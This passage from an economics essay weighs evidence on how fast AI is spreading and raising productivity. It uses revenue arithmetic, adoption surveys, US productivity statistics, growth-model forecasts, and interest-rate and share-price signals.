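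Changes in the question make longer comparisons unreliable. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling at large firms. Two months later the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and asked about any business function instead. The share of large firms reporting AI use went from about 12 per cent under the old wording to about 30 per cent by February 2026, and has kept rising. Since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order now requires, so the next rise or fall may also be hard to interpret.

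### Testing the claim of fast diffusion

Amodei expects trillions of dollars in revenue within one to five years of a "country of geniuses in a data center". We can work out what growth this would take. Patel put the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion. If AI companies start at $100 billion a year and their revenue grows by a factor of g every year, they reach a tenth of that wage bill, or $5 trillion, after

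ln(50) / ln(g) years

| Growth each year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Twofold | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 9.6 |

If the industry's revenue doubles every year, it will pass $1 trillion and get close to $5 trillion within the five years of Amodei's forecast. His forecast could therefore come true with much slower growth than Anthropic has had.

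But growth in the table never slows, and Amodei told Patel that growth would probably slow in 2026 because "the GDP is only so large". If revenue grows fivefold in the first year and each later year's growth factor is the square root of the one before (5, then 2.24, then 1.50), revenue levels off at $2.5 trillion, 25 times its starting level. If it grows tenfold in the first year and slows in the same way, it passes $5 trillion in the third year. One or two years of very fast growth are therefore weak evidence of where revenue will end up.

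The supply of AI chips also limits revenue growth. If revenue per chip stayed constant, the industry's revenue could grow only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, and would take 3.3 years to reach $5 trillion. To grow faster, the industry has to earn more from each chip. Better models make that possible, but competition between labs pushes prices down.

The arithmetic makes fast growth in revenue plausible. It doesn't follow that output would grow as fast.

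### Why revenue measures neither output nor benefit

Adding up the revenue of AI companies counts some money more than once. A customer might pay a start-up $100 for a legal research tool. The start-up then pays $60 of that to a lab, and the lab pays $40 to a cloud company. Together they report $200 in revenue, though the customer spent only $100. National accounts avoid this by counting only each company's value added.

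Revenue also doesn't measure how much work AI does. If a translation used to cost $50 and a model does it for $5, then $5 of revenue replaces $50 of wages. At that ratio, revenue equal to a tenth of the wage bill could replace all of it. But many customers use AI for work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and that revenue replaces no wages. Revenue can even fall while use rises. If the price falls by 90 per cent and customers use five times as much, revenue falls by half.

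Customers can benefit from AI much more or much less than they pay for it. Someone who learns from a free chatbot that a rash needs urgent treatment benefits greatly but adds nothing to revenue. If two opposing law firms use AI tools to file twice as many motions, they pay for the tools without making the country richer.

Amodei described tenfold growth at Anthropic, but some buyers of AI tools may not know yet whether the tools are worth the money. Start-ups can buy them with investors' money, and labs earn the same revenue whether or not those start-ups later succeed. Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI* reports that companies backed by venture capital are spending more on models, while established companies increasingly treat the bills as a cost to control.

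### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used AI tools by late 2024, a larger share than had used personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage. The study behind this comparison, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, found that personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years.

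"AI as Normal Technology" argues that generative AI's quicker uptake than the personal computer's doesn't prove faster diffusion. A computer was expensive, so someone who bought one probably meant to use it, while anyone can try a chatbot for free and forget about it. The paper looks instead at hours of use, which in the United States in August 2024 came to only 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers.

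More recent surveys also find that AI use is widespread but light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, and that more than two thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled an executive's speed during those hours, she would get less than 4 per cent more done in a 40-hour week.

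Small firms show the same pattern. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 business owners who had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme. The share using AI rose from 56 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent in 2026, but only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The 86 per cent is about four times the Census figure for small firms, probably because owners who sign up for business training are unusually keen to try new things.

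There are two good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. First, low cost is one reason AI spreads quickly, so it seems odd to discount the speed because of it. If the question is how soon people can benefit, it doesn't matter that they would have hesitated over a more expensive product. Second, hours of use showed how deeply people used AI better when they used only chatbots. Someone may now spend ten minutes instructing an agent that works all night, and a survey of work hours would record only the ten minutes.

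Measures that include the agents' work, such as the amount of text ChatGPT produces for organisations or the cost of the agents OpenAI's researchers use, have grown much faster. But this growth is concentrated among relatively few users. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

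Amodei is right that people and firms have started using AI faster than earlier technologies, but it is much less certain that they are also changing their work faster. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity, partly because it can help researchers invent other things, but they note that economies have historically absorbed revolutionary technologies slowly.

### The latest productivity figures

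The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures productivity in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government and most non-profit organisations. Productivity in this sector was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent within the quarter because output grew quickly while hours hardly changed. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

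Growth figures for a single quarter are a poor guide. In August, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent, and the bureau has since revised it to 2.1 per cent. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is larger than the half a point that Cowen expects AI to add.

The average since 2019 is more informative, but nearly half of that period came before ChatGPT. Growth over the latest year was slightly below the average, so there is no sign of further acceleration since agents became common. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had only a small effect so far and that the faster growth probably has earlier causes, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects later.

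AI could still account for part of the 0.6-point rise in productivity growth, from its old rate of 1.5 per cent to the latest 2.1 per cent. For AI to account for all of it, whatever sped up productivity before ChatGPT must have faded just as AI began to contribute. That is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that the earlier causes are still at work and AI adds less.

### Who sees AI in the data

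Economists disagree about whether AI's effect is visible in productivity statistics. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Gavekal, a financial research firm, is more confident. Exame's *Crescimento artificial* (2026) reports that the firm observed productivity rising in 13 of the last 14 quarters, with much of the gain in services, where AI should help most. But services make up most of the American economy, so much of any productivity gain would occur there, whatever its cause.

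Gavekal also explains why GDP growth has not sped up. GDP growth roughly equals productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. If productivity growth rises from 1.5 to 2 per cent while growth in hours falls from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, GDP growth stays at 2.3 per cent. America's labour force has been shrinking in 2026 because of immigration restrictions and an ageing population, so steady GDP growth doesn't rule out a gain from AI.

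Comparing industries should help, since AI can do more of the work in a bank than on a building site. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. The sector includes software companies, which adopted coding agents early, but it probably also includes much of the labs' own business. Carollo and colleagues say companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A lab whose sales grow faster than its staff raises the sector's measured productivity, even if its customers gain nothing.

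Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sort industries by how much of their work AI could affect. The top group includes information, finance, and professional and business services. Productivity has grown faster in this group than in other industries, but this was already true before generative AI, and the pattern has been fairly steady. The surge in the information sector has therefore not yet clearly spread to banks, law firms and consultancies.

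National accounts can't settle the question because they have no separate line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* tries to estimate AI's effect indirectly. In its main calculation, AI raises productivity, but the result is weaker under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

Company data haven't shown much effect from AI either. In March 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the bank saw gains of about 30 per cent in two uses of AI but no link between AI and productivity across the economy. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity at their firm in the past three years. According to Tom's Hardware, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, found in October 2026 that revenue per worker and profit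 margins were rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500 share index. He concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" outside the technology industry.

Slok's conclusion is too strong. If every hotel chain uses AI to save $5 on each booking, competition may force them to cut their prices by $5. Their margins then stay flat and their revenue per worker may fall, while guests pay less for the same room. To tell whether the hotels had become more productive, we would need to know how many rooms they sold per hour of work. His figures do show that shareholders of ordinary companies haven't gained much, which matters because those companies decide how much to spend on AI next year.

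Official statistics may also miss some benefits. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can look like falling output if the price index doesn't record them properly. Part of the gain can show up in an industry that buys AI rather than the one that makes it, and spending on new procedures may not count as investment, as in the J-curve. These problems could hide a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point, but are unlikely to hide an economy growing several times as fast as before.

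### Growth from building data centres

AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because spending on building data centres counts towards GDP. Furman puts investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of American GDP. That figure does not by itself show that AI already accounts for most of the country's growth.

Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP doesn't change. Furman estimated the overall effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, assuming that 75 per cent of the extra spending went on imports. In this estimate, the building boom had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 per cent including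 the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend.

The spending also displaces other activity, because the Fed raises interest rates when demand threatens to push up inflation. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP since 2023–24. Furman's estimates come from a single model and deliberately leave out productivity gains. They are a good reason not to treat faster growth during the boom, or slower growth after it, as evidence about how well firms use AI.

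### Growth forecasts and their assumptions

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to 30 per cent a year. They differ mostly because forecasters make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

The lowest forecasts come from task-based models, which multiply the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the savings on that work. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work, and that firms would find it profitable to use it for 23 per cent of that within ten years. This comes to 4.6 per cent of all work. He put the average cost saving at about 14 per cent, so the total gain is

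0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. That is less than a tenth of a point a year.

The formula is sound, but its inputs come from research on chatbots and earlier AI. If agents can instead affect half of all work, firms find this profitable in 60 per cent of cases, and the agents save 40 per cent, the gain is 12 per cent over ten years, or about 1.1 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with less pessimistic inputs in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a median estimate of about 0.7 points a year, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24.

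| Forecast | Size | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 point a year | Firms profitably use AI for about 5% of work within ten years |
| Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey | About 0.5 point a year | Their own firms' expectations for the next three years |
| Cowen | About 0.5 point a year | Other inputs become the bottleneck |
| Aghion and Bunel | About 0.7 point a year | AI affects more work and saves more on it |
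| Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario | Growth near 10% by 2040 | Machines everywhere improve as fast as computers |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Automation reaches most work much sooner than Jones expects |

The executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent in total over three years, or almost Cowen's half a point a year. They expect about half of this gain to come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. This mildly supports Cowen, since the executives know their own firms. But most use AI for less than two hours a week and may not know what agents can do.

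An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make incomes about 16 per cent higher after 30 years than they would otherwise have been. That is still far less growth than the labs' leaders describe.

Scenarios of very fast growth assume that machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Today, a country that doubled its factories would soon run out of people to staff them. If AI systems and robots supplied the labour too, the economy could keep reinvesting without running short of workers. Its growth rate would be roughly

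s × a − d

where s is the share of output that it reinvests, a is the yearly output from each dollar of machinery, and d is the share of machinery that wears out each year. If the economy reinvests 25 per cent and a fifth of the machines wear out every year, growth of 30 per cent requires each dollar of machinery to produce two dollars of output a year. At present a dollar of buildings and equipment produces roughly 30 to 40 cents. Very fast growth therefore needs machines that are much cheaper for what they produce, as well as able to do every job. Better AI might design such machines, but no chatbot or coding agent is evidence that it has.

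### What AI researchers expect

Forecasts of AI capability have changed a lot in a few years, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, a policy research organisation. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median forecast for full automation of labour was 2116, 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

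The 69-year gap between the answers for tasks and occupations mostly shows how unreliable such answers are. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two answers should be close together. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including the time businesses need to adopt the technology, which would make the gap strong support for slow diffusion. But the survey asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and it told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The respondents also answered in 2023, before coding agents existed.

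Forecasts on prediction websites have moved further. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, where members of the public predict future events, the expected arrival of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five, even under definitions that include robotics. These forecasters may well be right about capability, but they were not predicting how soon a hospital or a tax office would be able to use such AI.

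### Interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so some economists look for forecasts in market prices. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, makes the best-known argument of this kind. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so interest rates would rise if most investors expected explosive growth. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to kill everyone, because saving for the future would then be pointless.

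A standard formula relates the real interest rate r, which is the rate after inflation, to expected growth g:

r = ρ + θg

Here ρ measures people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly the value they place on extra money falls as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent implies an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent implies 11 per cent. The interest rate on a 30-year bond should reflect expected fast growth even if that growth is years away. If investors expected growth of 2 per cent for ten years and 10 per cent for the next 20, the average rate over the life of the bond would be about 8.3 per cent. In 2025, the US government could still borrow for 30 years at about 2.5 per cent above inflation.

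Interest rates are decent evidence that investors weren't counting on explosive growth, but weaker evidence that they were right, since few of them have special knowledge of AI. Someone who thinks that rates are too low may also have to wait years for them to rise, and could lose a lot of money in the meantime.

The formula also assumes that savers will share in the growth. A programmer who expects AI to enrich the owners of data centres and take away her job should save more, and people like her would push interest rates down. Rates can also rise for other reasons. In Furman's simulation, they rise because building data centres adds to demand, even though he assumes no gain in productivity. A moderate rise in rates would therefore be weak evidence about expected growth.

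### Share prices

Share prices seem to give more reason for optimism. Furman calculates that seven companies involved in building AI account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. The seven companies more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

But a share price reflects one company's expected profits rather than benefits to everyone. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), Furman points out that customers can easily switch between AI models, and that Claude will even help a user who complains about its price move to ChatGPT. If this keeps prices low, AI could make the economy much richer while making investors in AI much poorer. Bernstein thinks AI is probably a bubble, because the companies' spending is out of proportion to any plausible earnings and increasingly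 relies on borrowed money. He also expects AI to raise productivity significantly, which is compatible with its being a bubble.

A cleverer approach is to study companies that use AI rather than sell it. Mukherjee's *The AI productivity boom has begun* describes research by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists on firms such as eBay and Airbnb, which depend on software but mainly sell something else. They measured how strongly each firm's shares moved with an index of AI companies, and whether the link was stronger at firms that spent more on programmers. They left out software companies and chip suppliers. They estimate that between November 2022 and December 2025, investors came to expect gains equivalent to a permanent 32.6 per cent rise in programmers' productivity.

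This figure reflects what investors expect, not a measured gain. Firms with many programmers may also attract investors who are enthusiastic about AI in general, which would produce a similar pattern. Even if the figure is right, it implies only a small effect on the economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American costs. If programmers produce 32.6 per cent more per hour, a given amount of software takes about a quarter less of their time, which gives a one-time cut of at most half a per cent in the economy's total costs. Investors' expectations about programmers are therefore compatible with Cowen's view of growth.

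### What would count as evidence within a few years

The larger AI's effect on productivity growth, the sooner it could be detected. If growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by about one percentage point, averaging over n years reduces the error to about 1/√n points. To rule out chance, we would want the gain from AI to be at least twice that error. A gain of two points would then be detectable after about a year, and a gain of one point after four. A gain of half a point would take about 16 years, even if we knew exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

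National statistics could therefore confirm or rule out very fast growth by 2030, but they won't show whether Cowen or Acemoglu is closer to the truth. We would need more detailed evidence from industries and firms to judge that.

| What we might see by 2030 | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth above 4% for three years while hours worked hold steady | Fast diffusion |
| Banks, law firms and consultancies pull away from industries that use little AI | Fast diffusion |
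| Most large firms use agents every day, but productivity still grows by about 2% a year | Slow diffusion |
| Models keep improving, but AI revenue grows by less than 50% a year | Slow diffusion |
| AI revenue doubles or triples each year | Either |
| AI share prices collapse | Either |
| Firms hire fewer young people for office jobs | Either |

The first row includes hours because productivity often jumps in a recession, when firms lay off their least productive workers. Soto and colleagues also recommend watching the gap in growth between the industries that AI affects most and other industries, but warn that it may have other causes. The most affected industries were already growing faster, so a change in the gap's trend would be more convincing evidence of AI's effect than its size.

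Rapid growth in AI revenue is consistent with slow diffusion, because labs can sell a lot of AI to firms that haven't yet benefited much from it. On Cowen's view, firms might even keep increasing their spending on AI while other bottlenecks prevent most of the benefit. If revenue stalled while the models kept improving, Amodei's position would be harder to defend, though we would need to check that use wasn't still growing as prices fell.

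A fall in share prices would be poor evidence against fast diffusion, though it would probably attract the most attention. Furman estimates that an end to the building boom and the loss of the share-price gains would take about half a percentage point off American growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That could easily offset a gain from AI in the GDP figures. Investors lost fortunes on internet and telecommunications companies in the dot-com crash, yet American productivity grew by roughly 4 per cent a year in 2002 and 2003.
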